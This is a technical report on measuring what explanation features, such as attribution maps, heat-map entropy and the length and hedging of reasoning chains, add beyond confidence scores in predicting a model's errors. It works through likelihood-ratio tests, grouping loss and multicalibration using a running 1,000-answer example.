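# Estimating what explanations add to confidence scores in predicting model errors

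## The question and a worked example

Error prediction is the task of estimating how likely each of a machine-learning model's answers is to be wrong. Users need this estimate to decide which answers to act on and which to pass to a person. Most models already supply a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Many systems now also supply an explanation, such as a map of the parts of the input that influenced the answer, or a text in which a language model works towards the answer step by step. Explanations vary from case to case, so they may contain information about likely errors that is missing from the confidence score. This report asks whether they do, and how much they add. Medical researchers have long asked a similar statistical question when they test whether a new blood marker improves a forecast that doctors can already make from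 a tumour's size and stage.

### From an explanation to a number

A statistical method cannot use an explanation until someone has turned it into numbers. Ye and Durrett did this for text in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021). They applied question-answering models, which they treated as closed boxes, to passages unlike the training data. To explain an answer, they used LIME and SHAP, which mask different sets of words in the input, record how the model's output changes, and fit a simple linear model to those changes. A word's weight in the linear model is its attribution, a measure of how much the word counted towards the answer. Ye and Durrett then sorted the words by type and added up the attributions within each type. One resulting feature is the total attribution to proper nouns in the question, on the reasoning that a model that neglects those names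 is more likely to answer wrongly.

For images the usual explanation is a heat map. Grad-CAM, a common way of making one, combines a classifier's internal feature maps according to how strongly each affects the score of the chosen class. Normalised entropy measures how scattered the heat map is, from 0 when all the weight sits on one pixel to 1 when it spreads evenly. *A deep learning approach to fight illicit trafficking of antiquities* reported that objects the network had misclassified often showed a more scattered map. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, where the mean entropy over 3,205 test images was 0.44 for right answers and 0.79 for wrong ones. In *Optimised Deep Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification*, however, the best two networks had slightly less scattered maps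 when they were wrong (0.840 against 0.850, and 0.897 against 0.930), though they made only 23 and 19 errors.

A written chain of reasoning offers different features. One is its length in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. Another is the frequency of words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which models tend to write when they revisit their own work. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, used a small open language model to sample 16 chains for each of 500 maths problems. On competition problems, chains that ended in a wrong answer contained 6.7 of these words per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8 for chains that ended in a right answer. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 7.7 and 6.9.

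### Correctness, confidence and the two models

The problem has three variables. Z is correctness, which equals 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. C is the confidence score, the number the model or system already outputs as a measure of its certainty. For a classifier, C is often the highest softmax probability, which is the probability it gives its top answer. For generated text, C may be the log-probability of the answer. E represents the explanation features, which can be one number, such as the entropy of a heat map, or a list of thousands.

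A confidence score can be good in two ways that have little to do with each other. It is calibrated if, among answers given confidence c, a share c is right:

P(Z = 1 | C = c) = c.

Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of answers and implies nothing about any single answer in the group. A score can also be good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If a model is right three times in four and reports 0.75 for every answer, its score is perfectly calibrated but its AUROC is 0.5.

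Log loss responds to both properties. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened, averaged over cases. If a predictor puts the chance that answer i is right at qᵢ, its log loss over n answers is

−(1/n) Σ [zᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)].

If the predictor gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being right, the log loss is 0.105 when the answer is right and 2.303 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes dominate the average. Log loss is a strictly proper score, meaning a predictor minimizes its expected loss only by reporting the true probabilities.

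The baseline model estimates the chance that an answer is right from C alone, and the full model estimates it from C and E together. The baseline model is the special case of the full model in which E has no effect, so the two are nested. Fitting the baseline model already corrects a miscalibrated confidence score, so the full model's advantage should not include that correction. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) follows this pattern for language models. It fits a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) on five features, one of which describes the geometry of the reasoning text, and then refits it without that feature. The drop in AUROC is the geometry feature's contribution. The other four features mostly measure agreement between repeated samples or between models, so the drop shows what geometry adds to agreement, and a different baseline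 could give a different result.

Incremental information is what E tells about Z when C is already known. The null hypothesis is that there is none:

P(Z | C, E) = P(Z | C).

In words, the explanation features make no difference to the error rate once the confidence score is fixed. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, state the same condition for medical markers as conditional independence between the new marker and the outcome, given the established predictors. E and Z may still be related overall when the condition holds. The condition also doesn't determine whether the explanation is faithful, meaning whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Explanation features can predict errors even if the explanation is unfaithful, and can add nothing even if it is faithful. Brom found that confidence is a poor guide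 to faithfulness too. Across the decision models he tested, the rank correlation between a decision's probability and the fidelity of its explanation never exceeded 0.38 in absolute value.

### Why a feature's own accuracy is not enough

The natural first experiment is to test how well a feature separates right answers from wrong ones by itself. Entropy does this well in the blood-cell result, where the averages of 0.44 and 0.79 are far apart and the standard deviations are below 0.1. But Mehmood and colleagues also found that entropy had a correlation of −0.91 with the classifier's confidence, so images with scattered maps were mostly ones on which the classifier was already unsure. The two averages can't show whether entropy contains new information or is only a noisy copy of the confidence score, because the gap would look much the same either way. There are also at most a few dozen errors,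 and all the images come from 16 patients, so the paper presents the figures as descriptive and reports no significance test.

Mallappa's chains show that an apparent signal can disappear once chain length is accounted for. The confidence score was the lowest average token confidence over any stretch of 2,048 tokens. Among chains for the same problem, its AUROC was 0.585 on the competition problems and 0.625 on the word problems, while preferring shorter chains gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa subtracted the part of the score that chain length predicts, the AUROC of the remainder was 0.486 and 0.520, which is about chance. Only 31 of the competition problems had both right and wrong chains, and the interval around 0.486 runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest leftover signal remains possible there. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) similarly describes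 hedging words in language-model output as a proxy for length. In Mallappa's case the confidence score repeated a simple property of the reasoning text, but an explanation's apparent signal could likewise repeat the confidence score.

Vickers and colleagues' general rule is to evaluate a new marker X* by comparing a model that contains the established information X with a model that contains both X and X*. Comparing a model with X alone to a model with X* alone shows which is the better predictor, but that matters only to someone who must choose between them. A user who already has the confidence score never has to make that choice.

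A feature can also look worthless alone and still add information. Suppose 500 answers have confidence 0.9, with 50 errors, and another 500 have confidence 0.6, with 200 errors. A warning sign appears on 300 of the more confident answers, 40 of them wrong, and on 100 of the less confident ones, 60 of them wrong. Overall, marked and unmarked answers have the same 25% error rate (100 of 400 and 150 of 600). But at confidence 0.9, the error rate is 13% for marked answers and 5% for unmarked ones, and at confidence 0.6 the rates are 60% and 35%. The totals hide this difference because the sign appears more often on confident answers, which are wrong less often. A researcher who screened features by their individual AUROC would have discarded the sign.

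### Two flags on 1,000 answers

The methods that follow use the same 1,000 answers as a running example, with a different pair of flags. Of the 500 answers with confidence 0.9, 450 are right, and of the 500 with confidence 0.6, 300 are right, so the score is calibrated. Overall, 750 answers are right and 250 are wrong. Flag 1, "attribution is scattered", is raised when the entropy of the heat map passes some limit. Flag 2 is some other yes-or-no property of the explanation. Each flag marks 100 of the high-confidence answers and 300 of the low-confidence ones. The flags differ only in which of the flagged answers are right.

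| Confidence | Flag | Answers | Right, flag 1 | Error rate, flag 1 | Right, flag 2 | Error rate, flag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | not raised | 400 | 380 | 5% | 360 | 10% |
| 0.9 | raised | 100 | 70 | 30% | 90 | 10% |
| 0.6 | not raised | 200 | 150 | 25% | 120 | 40% |
| 0.6 | raised | 300 | 150 | 50% | 180 | 40% |
| both | not raised | 600 | 530 | 11.7% | 480 | 20% |
| both | raised | 400 | 220 | 45% | 270 | 32.5% |

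The bottom two rows show what a study would report if it looked at each flag alone, and both flags appear to predict errors. Answers with flag 1 are wrong 45% of the time, against 11.7% for answers without it. Answers with flag 2 are wrong 32.5% of the time, against 20% for answers without it, a smaller difference but one that a study of 1,000 answers would easily detect. Used alone as scores, flag 1 has an AUROC of 0.71 and flag 2 has 0.58, both above chance. The confidence score has an AUROC of 0.70.

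The upper four rows hold confidence fixed, and there the flags differ. The error rate at confidence 0.9 is 10% with or without flag 2, and at confidence 0.6 it is 40% with or without it. The null hypothesis therefore holds exactly for flag 2, which adds nothing once the confidence score is known. Flag 2 appears to predict errors because it is raised more often on low-confidence answers, which are wrong more often. Low-confidence answers make up three quarters of the answers with flag 2 and one third of those without it, which gives overall error rates of exactly 32.5% and 20%. This is re-encoding, in which a feature predicts errors only because it carries the confidence score in another form.

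With flag 1, by contrast, the error rate rises from 5% to 30% at confidence 0.9 and from 25% to 50% at confidence 0.6, so P(Z | C, E) differs from P(Z | C) at both levels. A high-confidence answer with flag 1 is right 70% of the time, and a low-confidence answer without it is right 75% of the time, so someone who can accept only some of the answers should prefer the second, even though its confidence score is lower. This is consistent with calibration, because at confidence 0.9 the 400 answers without the flag are right 95% of the time and the 100 with it are right 70% of the time, which averages to 90%.

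Flag 1 also appears mostly on low-confidence answers, the pattern that makes flag 2 useless. Part of flag 1's overall gap of 45% against 11.7% therefore repeats information in the confidence score, and the rest is new. Real features are usually mixed in this way, and the practical problem is to measure the new part.

### Four ways to measure the gain

With two confidence levels and one flag, reading down a column of the table is enough. Real confidence scores are continuous, there may be thousands of features, and the error rates come from a finite sample, so we need a more systematic method than a table. Four measures are in common use. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012) proved in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance* that, for the true probabilities, the null hypothesis above is equivalent to no gain in AUROC, and to no gain on several other performance measures. When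 the null hypothesis is false, the measures no longer agree, because they describe different things.

A test statistic, such as the one from a likelihood-ratio test of the two nested models, measures the strength of the evidence against the null hypothesis. It grows with the number of answers, so ten times as many answers with the error rates of flag 1 would give a statistic ten times as large, although the flag would be no more useful. A weak predictor can also give a highly significant result. *Limitations of the odds ratio in gauging the performance* (2004) gives the example of a medical marker with an odds ratio of 3, so the odds of a positive result are three times as high in people with the disease. If the marker is positive in 10% of healthy people, it is positive in only 25% of people with the disease. Flag 1 also has an odds ratio of 3 among the low-confidence answers.

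The gain in AUROC measures how much better the full model ranks right answers above wrong ones than the baseline does, across all pairs of right and wrong answers. It counts every part of the ranking, including parts no user will act on. The gain in selective risk at a given coverage is closer to practice. Coverage is the share of answers a user accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The gain is the drop in that error rate when the user selects answers with the full model instead of the baseline. It depends on the coverage chosen and is always zero at full coverage, because the user then accepts every answer with either model.

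Conditional mutual information, written I(Z;E|C), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Z from learning E when C is already known, measured in bits (base-2 logarithms) or nats (base-e logarithms). It equals the difference in expected log loss between the baseline model and the full model when both report the true probabilities. It doesn't require choosing a threshold or coverage, and it is zero for flag 2 and positive for flag 1. However, it doesn't account for how the information would be used, so a feature can add a measurable fraction of a bit without changing any decision.

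## What an explanation can add, and why it often repeats confidence

### The ceiling

Most explanation methods compute their output from the input and the model, which limits how much the result can add to the confidence score. Let X stand for the input. Grad-CAM builds its heat map from the image and the network's fixed weights, so someone with the image and the network could reproduce the map unaided. Given X, then, E carries no further information about Z, and the chain rule of mutual information gives

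I(Z;X|C) = I(Z;E|C) + I(Z;X|C,E).

The last term cannot be negative, so

I(Z;E|C) ≤ I(Z;X|C).

An explanation can add at most what the whole input adds. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can lose information but cannot create any. SHAP and similar methods also use random numbers, but the bound still holds because those numbers are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

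The bound needs a small change for language models that sample their answers. The same question can produce two chains of reasoning that end in different answers, so a chain gives information about the answer that the question alone does not. Adding the answer A to the input X corrects the bound: I(Z;E|C) ≤ I(Z;X,A|C).

The ceiling on what an explanation can add is often high. In the running example, the uncertainty about correctness is 0.325 nats at confidence 0.9 and 0.673 nats at confidence 0.6, or 0.499 on average, and nothing can add more than that average. Flag 1 adds 0.038 nats. For a maths problem, the question and the proposed answer together determine whether the answer is right, so the ceiling equals all the uncertainty that remains once the confidence score is known. The ceiling is lower when the input doesn't determine the outcome, as when a blurred X-ray could belong to a sick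 patient or a healthy one.

### Grouping loss

Researchers on calibration call the same quantity grouping loss. It is the loss that remains after calibration because cases with the same confidence score differ in their true chance of being right. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive it as the middle term of a three-part split. Applied to a confidence score, the split under log loss is

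expected log loss = miscalibration + I(Z;X|C) + H(Z|X).

H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the input perfectly, so no explanation of the usual kind can reduce it. Recalibrating the score reduces only the miscalibration term. The baseline model is a recalibration of C, so if it recalibrates well, E can reduce only the grouping loss. The same limit applies to ranking. The best order in which to accept answers is by their true chance of being right given the input. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that recalibrating with an increasing function does little to bring a score closer to that order, because it rarely reorders the answers.

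Let Q be P(Z = 1 | X), the true chance of being right. Under squared error, where the loss on a case is (C − Z)², the grouping loss is the variance of Q among cases with the same score, averaged over scores. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an extreme example in which the score is always 0.5, but the true chance is 0.9 for half the cases and 0.1 for the other half. The score is perfectly calibrated, yet its grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16 out of a total loss of 0.25.

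Q can't be observed directly, because each input usually appears once, with one outcome. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) showed how to estimate a lower bound on how much Q varies among cases with the same score. They divide the cases at each score into groups, take the share of positive outcomes in each group, and compute the variance between groups. This is a lower bound because it leaves out variation within groups.

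An explanation feature supplies such groups. At confidence 0.9, flag 1 separates answers into groups that are right 95% and 70% of the time, giving a variance of 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010. At confidence 0.6, the groups are right 75% and 50% of the time, and the variance is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015. The average is 0.0125, compared with a total squared error of 0.165 for the calibrated score. Flag 2 gives exactly zero, which does not rule out grouping loss, since flag 1 reveals some in the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues sum the squared error over both outcomes, right and wrong, which doubles the figure for flag 1 to 0.025, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

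Confidence scores rarely repeat exactly, so researchers sort them into bins, and wide bins inflate the estimate of grouping loss. If one bin runs from 0.5 to 1, answers at 0.55 and 0.95 are treated as having the same score, and the difference in their accuracy counts as grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate the part of the loss that binning creates and subtract it. Without this correction, any explanation feature that merely distinguishes 0.55 from 0.95 will seem to add information beyond the confidence score.

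In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss. They asked the language model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored its confidence by whether repeated answers agreed. The score was close to calibrated overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but badly off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Even so, the lower bound was only 0.0021 for birth dates, 0.0003 for company founders and 0.0095 for composers, on the scale where flag 1 scores 0.025. When the model instead stated its confidence as a number, the bound for composers rose to 0.0955. How much an explanation can add therefore depends heavily on which confidence score it has to improve on.

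### Predicting the loss and multicalibration

A theorem by Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, turns this limit into a test of the confidence score. Any probability estimate implies an estimate of its own loss, called the self-estimate. If the chance of being right is C, the expected squared error is C(1 − C), which is 0.09 at confidence 0.9 and 0.24 at 0.6. A loss predictor is a second model that estimates the loss on each case, possibly using extra features. Its advantage is how much lower its mean squared error is than the self-estimate's.

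The theorem links this advantage to multicalibration. A score is multicalibrated over a collection of groups if it is calibrated inside each group as well as overall. More generally, groups can have graded membership, which a weight function c expresses with values between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest value of

|E[(Z − C) · c(C, E)]|

over all the weight functions under consideration. Gollakota and colleagues work with a predictor of any yes-or-no label; here the label is correctness. They proved that a loss predictor with advantage α yields a weight function whose error is at least α/2. Conversely, a violation of size β, in weight functions of a related form, yields a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². A loss predictor can therefore beat the self-estimate only if the score violates multicalibration.

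The proof uses the fact that, for squared error, the actual loss differs from the self-estimate by exactly (Z − C)(1 − 2C). A loss predictor improves on the self-estimate only if its corrections correlate with that difference. Multiplying the correction by (1 − 2C) then gives the weight function that detects the violation. In the running example, weighting answers without flag 1 by +1 and answers with it by −1 gives an error of 0.10. With flag 2, every weight function gives an error of zero.

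At C = 0.5, the factor (1 − 2C) is zero, so the squared error is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. Flag 1 lowers the chance of being right by 25 points at both confidence levels, but it raises the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.25 at confidence 0.9 and only from 0.21 to 0.26 at confidence 0.6. The best loss predictor that uses flag 1 has an advantage of 0.0035, and 0.0032 of that comes from the high-confidence answers. A study that predicts losses instead of errors will therefore miss most of what a feature adds at confidences near 0.5.

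A developer can therefore use an explanation feature that adds information to a confidence score to correct that score. After a thorough correction, the feature has nothing left to add. Experiments by Gollakota and colleagues on two tabular datasets, about credit default and bank marketing, fit this account. Loss predictors had a negligible advantage over the well-calibrated models (logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks) and a clear advantage over those that were not well calibrated (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees).

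The argument does not apply to features that use information the network never received. A hospital that uses a network trained on X-rays may also hold the patient's history or a doctor's notes. A feature that draws on such material, for example by comparing the heat map with the spot a radiologist marked, is no longer a function of X. Neither the ceiling nor a score that is multicalibrated on the network's own inputs limits what it can add.

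### The ideal reader and real ones

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved a similar result about decisions. Their ideal agent knows the joint distribution of features, predictions, explanations and outcomes, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If the explanation is a function of the features and the prediction, this agent's expected payoff is the same with or without it. The proof uses David Blackwell's theorem that if one signal can be generated from another, nobody can make better decisions with the first than an ideal agent makes with the second. The result holds for any decision task, whatever its payoffs.

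The incremental information in E can still be above zero, because I(Z;E|C) gives the agent only the confidence score, whereas Guo and colleagues give it the whole input. Their result shows that an explanation offers easier access to information the input already contains. They describe two kinds of agent that can use an explanation, and people are plausibly both. A misinformed agent extracts only a noisy version of what the features contain, and an explanation may make the useful part easier to find. A misoptimising agent has the right beliefs but makes errors when choosing an action.

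The evidence on whether explanations help people is mixed. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Word heat maps raised accuracy by 0.10 and similar examples raised it by 0.08, but heat maps that highlighted words at random still raised it by 0.07. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so that gain must have come from a change in how people read or how much they relied on the model. In a second experiment, on the sentiment of product reviews, explanations changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Explanations can also mislead. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study of chain-of-thought explanations, treats it as well established that a confident tone raises readers' trust even when the answer is wrong.

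An error predictor can also extract only some of the information in its input. With a few thousand labelled answers, it cannot learn from raw pixels which images the network gets wrong, but it may learn this from a ten-number summary of a heat map. If so, the summary improves the predictor even though it contains less information than the image. The summary can help only if it contains information other than the confidence score, and several common explanation methods copy the score into their output by construction.

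### Attributions that add up to the score

Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, treat the features of an input as if they joined the model one at a time. A feature's attribution is the change in the output f when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. Within one order the changes telescope:

(f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (fₙ − fₙ₋₁) = fₙ − f₀,

where f₀ is the output with no features present and fₙ the output for the full input. Every order gives the same sum, so the averages also add up to the model's output minus the baseline f₀.

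Integrated gradients reach the same total by another route. The method starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Summing over i turns the integrand into the rate at which f changes along the line, and its integral is f(x) − f(x′).

If f is the confidence score and the baseline is the same for every case, then C equals a constant plus the sum of the attributions. An error predictor that receives the full attribution vector therefore also receives the confidence score, even if its designer didn't include it. For example, with a baseline of 0.5, attributions of 0.25, 0.20 and −0.05 give a confidence of 0.9, and attributions of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 give 0.6. A classifier trained on such vectors can match the score's accuracy by adding up the three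 attributions. This remains possible when attributions are grouped. When Ye and Durrett added up attributions by word type, the group totals still summed to the overall total wherever each word belonged to one type. LIME has no exact identity like this, but its linear model approximates the output, so its weights also contain much of the same information as the score.

Any new information lies in how the total is divided among the features. Attributions of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 also give confidence 0.9, but they put half the weight on the third feature instead of most of it on the first. The identity doesn't determine measures that depend only on this division, such as each feature's share of the total absolute attribution, the rank order of the features, the entropy of a heat map, and the share of the map that falls on the background. These measures can still be related to confidence, though.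 Normalised entropy doesn't depend on the total, but it tracked confidence closely in the blood-cell images.

Another option is to explain the logit, the number a classifier computes for each class before softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. With two classes and a single logit, this adds nothing to confidence, since the probability is a fixed function of that logit. With many classes, one logit doesn't determine the probability, because softmax responds only to differences between logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds the same quantity to every logit of a network. This left the probabilities unchanged, but the Grad-CAM map computed from the logits no longer located the football in the picture. Explanations of logits can therefore vary while confidence stays fixed, but the variation may be unrelated to errors.

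### Gradients that shrink as confidence rises

Simple saliency maps use the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. If a two-class model computes a logit z and reports the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the gradient is

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.24 at p = 0.6. If the logit is equally sensitive to the pixels in two images with these confidences, the map for the less confident answer is 24 times as strong. Any feature based on the map's overall size, such as its mean or maximum, will then predict errors because it contains p(1 − p). The gradient of the loss has the same problem. *GAUGE* (2026) notes that the gradient of −log p with respect to the logits shrinks towards zero as the model grows more certain. In the two-class case its size is 1 − p, which is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.4 at p = 0.6, a ratio of 40.

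With many classes the other logits enter too, but the same factor comes out in front. For the top class t, with probabilities pⱼ and logits zⱼ,

∂pₜ/∂x = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · [∂zₜ/∂x − Σⱼ≠ₜ (pⱼ/(1 − pₜ)) ∂zⱼ/∂x].

The bracketed term compares the top class's logit with a weighted average of the other classes' logits. Dividing the map by its total size cancels the factor exactly and leaves the pattern in the bracketed term, so this mechanism does not affect scale-free features of a gradient map.

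Taking the gradient of the logit, as *GAUGE* does, also removes the factor, but this only partly solves the problem. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gradually brightened ImageNet images from black to normal and found that the Inception network's logit for the top class levelled off, as did its probability. A flat logit has a small gradient, so if flatness goes with high confidence, the gradient still partly reflects the confidence score.

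Instability between repeated explanations can also partly repeat the information in a confidence score. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran SHAP on the same predictions and found that the explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (at least 0.9 or at most 0.1). But some confident predictions had feature rankings as unstable as random ones, perhaps because their attributions were so small that slight fluctuations changed the order.

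### Explanations that grow near the decision boundary

A minimal sufficient explanation is a set of input features that is enough to fix the model's answer, but would no longer be enough if any feature were removed. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes such sets for image classifiers. The method uses a program that proves properties of neural networks to find pixels that can all vary by up to ε at once without changing the predicted class. The remaining pixels are the explanation, and its size is the number of pixels it contains.

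A linear model shows why explanation size follows confidence. Suppose the model predicts class 1 when the margin, w·x + b, is positive. Letting feature i vary by ε can lower the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|, so the prediction holds as long as the combined effect of the features left free to vary stays below the margin. The explanation consists of the remaining features. If there are ten features and each can lower the margin by 0.1, a margin of 0.75 leaves seven free and an explanation of three, while a margin of 0.25 leaves two free and an explanation of eight. Each feature has the same effect for every input, so the size of the smallest explanation depends only on the margin. The confidence score already contains the margin, so for this model and this kind of explanation, size adds no information.

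Because a neural network is not linear, the size of an explanation can add information beyond confidence. Two images with the same confidence can differ in how sharply the output falls when pixels change, and the image with the steeper fall needs a larger explanation. For handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues report average sizes of 177 pixels for right answers and 399 for wrong ones, but these averages don't show whether the gap comes from this effect or from the margin. The gap can also be small. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) measured a related kind of minimal pixel set on ImageNet and found that the sets were only 2.6% larger for wrong answers.

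An explanation's size also depends on which minimal set the method returns. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) distinguishes between a set from which no feature can be dropped and the smallest such set, which is harder to find. Wu and colleagues compute the first kind, so their sizes partly reflect the order in which the program tries the pixels.

Defining sufficient explanations differently could weaken their link to the margin. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that an ordinary sufficient explanation uses the decision boundary as its threshold, and it replaces the boundary with a confidence level that the user chooses. If the threshold instead sat a fixed distance below each answer's own score, every answer would have the same margin to use up. The linear model would then give explanations of one constant size, and any variation in the size of a network's explanations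 would come from its local sensitivity. Apart from the size of the set, the margin alone does not determine which pixels belong to it.

### Hedging and length in written reasoning

No mathematical identity forces a text explanation to contain the confidence score, but two regularities have much the same effect. Harder problems tend to need more steps, so long reasoning chains are associated with low accuracy. Long chains also contain more hedging words, such as "maybe", because they have more text.

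Some confidence scores depend directly on length, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each of which is zero or negative. At an average of −0.05 per token, a chain of 500 tokens scores −25 and one of 1,000 tokens scores −50. If C is this sum, length largely repeats the information in C. If C is the average per token, or the log-probability of the final answer alone, this arithmetic link disappears and length can add more information.

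The final answer's log-probability is an odd baseline for models that reason at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* fitted a linear combination of six signals to Qwen3-8B, an open model that can answer with or without a written chain. The weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it, so when the model reasoned, a more confident final token was associated with error if the other signals were held fixed. The paper suggests that the chain has already committed the model to an answer, and that the last token reflects how firmly. The reversal did not appear in the larger 32B version, where both weights were negative. Features of the chain may add more to this baseline than to one based on agreement between samples.

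Hedging words are a noisy sign of doubt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each chain after which the answer no longer changed. Words such as "wait" or "but" at the start of a sentence were among the most common markers both before and after that point, so they do not show that the model is still revising its answer. Confident wording is no more reliable as a sign of knowledge. In *VisionTrap* (2025), models used mostly assertive language to justify their answers to unanswerable questions about images.

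Counting hedging words per token removes the most direct effect of length. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) also compares the amount of hedging with the amount of checking, on the view that doubt the model has resolved differs from doubt it has left open. It builds a separate vocabulary for each model, because models hedge in different words. Features of the explanation's content depend least on length or hedging. A wrong sum in a short, fluent and assertive chain of reasoning can leave the length, hedging count and log-probability almost unchanged, but a program that rechecks the arithmetic will still find it.

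## Comparing nested models

The classical test for incremental information fits the baseline and full models to the same answers and compares how well they fit.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Logistic regression models the log-odds that an answer is right, ln[P/(1 − P)], as a weighted sum of the predictors. The likelihood-ratio test uses this model in four steps.

1. Fit the baseline model, with log-odds β₀ + β₁C, by choosing the weights that give the observed outcomes the highest probability. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, ℓ_base.
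2. Fit the full model, which adds one or more terms for E, to the same answers and record ℓ_full.
3. Compute D = 2(ℓ_full − ℓ_base).
4. Compare D with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom for each weight added.

D can't be negative, because the full model could always set its extra weights to zero. Even useless features therefore raise it a little. By Wilks's theorem, if E adds nothing and the sample is large compared with the number of weights, D follows a chi-square distribution, whose mean equals its degrees of freedom.

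In the running example, C takes only two values, so the baseline model's two weights reproduce the rates of 0.9 and 0.6 exactly, and ℓ_base is −499.0. The full model adds the flag and the product of the flag and C, so its four weights can match the rates in all four cells of the table exactly. For flag 1, ℓ_full is −460.9, and D is therefore 76.3 on 2 degrees of freedom. If the flag added nothing, D would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time and would reach 76.3 with a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁷. For flag 2, both models fit the same rates, so D is zero.

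Log loss is −ℓ/n, so dividing D by 2n gives the drop in log loss per answer, 76.3/2,000 = 0.038 nats. In this case, the drop is also the conditional mutual information. The division removes the dependence on sample size.

Without the product term, the model has a single weight for the flag, so the flag must multiply the odds of an error by the same factor at both confidence levels. The best common factor is 4.0, while the actual factors are 8.1 at confidence 0.9 and 3 at confidence 0.6. D falls to 69.1 on 1 degree of freedom, so leaving out the product misses about a tenth of the gain. The form of the confidence term also matters. If the log-odds aren't linear in C, a feature that only repeats information in C can improve the fit by supplying the missing curve.

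The Wald test requires fitting only the full model. It divides an estimated weight by its standard error, squares the ratio, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution on 1 degree of freedom. In the model with a single weight for flag 1, the weight has an absolute value of 1.40 (the logarithm of 4.0) and a standard error of 0.17. The squared ratio is 65.6, close to the 69.1 from the likelihood-ratio test.

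Vickers and colleagues ran both tests on simulated data sets of 500 patients, repeating each set-up 2,000 times. At a nominal 5% level, the tests gave a significant result for an uninformative marker in 4.3% to 5.9% of runs. When the marker's mean differed by 0.2 standard deviations between patients with and without the outcome, they detected it in 59% to 74% of runs. DeLong's test, which compares the two models' AUROCs, detected it far less often.

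### Measures that divide up the credit

Some studies instead divide the explained variation among the predictors. The LMG measure, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, is the Shapley value applied to the predictors of a regression. For each predictor, it averages the increase in R², the share of variance explained, over every order in which the predictors can be added.

A predictor that enters before C gets credit for everything it shares with C, and LMG's average keeps part of that credit. In the running example, the confidence score alone explains 12% of the variance in correctness. Flag 2 explains 2% if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so LMG gives it 1%, although it adds nothing to the confidence score. Flag 1 explains 14.2% if it enters first and 6.7% if it enters second, so LMG gives it 10.4% and ranks it above the confidence score, which gets 8.2%. For a user who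 already has the confidence score, the relevant figure for flag 1 is 6.7%.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, report both kinds of number. They located the internal units that a language model uses for sums written in digits, and measured how strongly sums written in words engage the same units. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, they put this "circuit loading" into one regression with two confidence measures and two probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's activations to predict correctness. By LMG, circuit loading explained 11.0% of the variance for English problems, about as much as the stronger confidence measure (11.9%). For Spanish problems the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. These shares don't show what circuit loading adds to confidence. The evidence for that is its weight in the joint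 regression, which was positive and significant in English, Spanish and Italian (0.127, 0.030 and 0.031).

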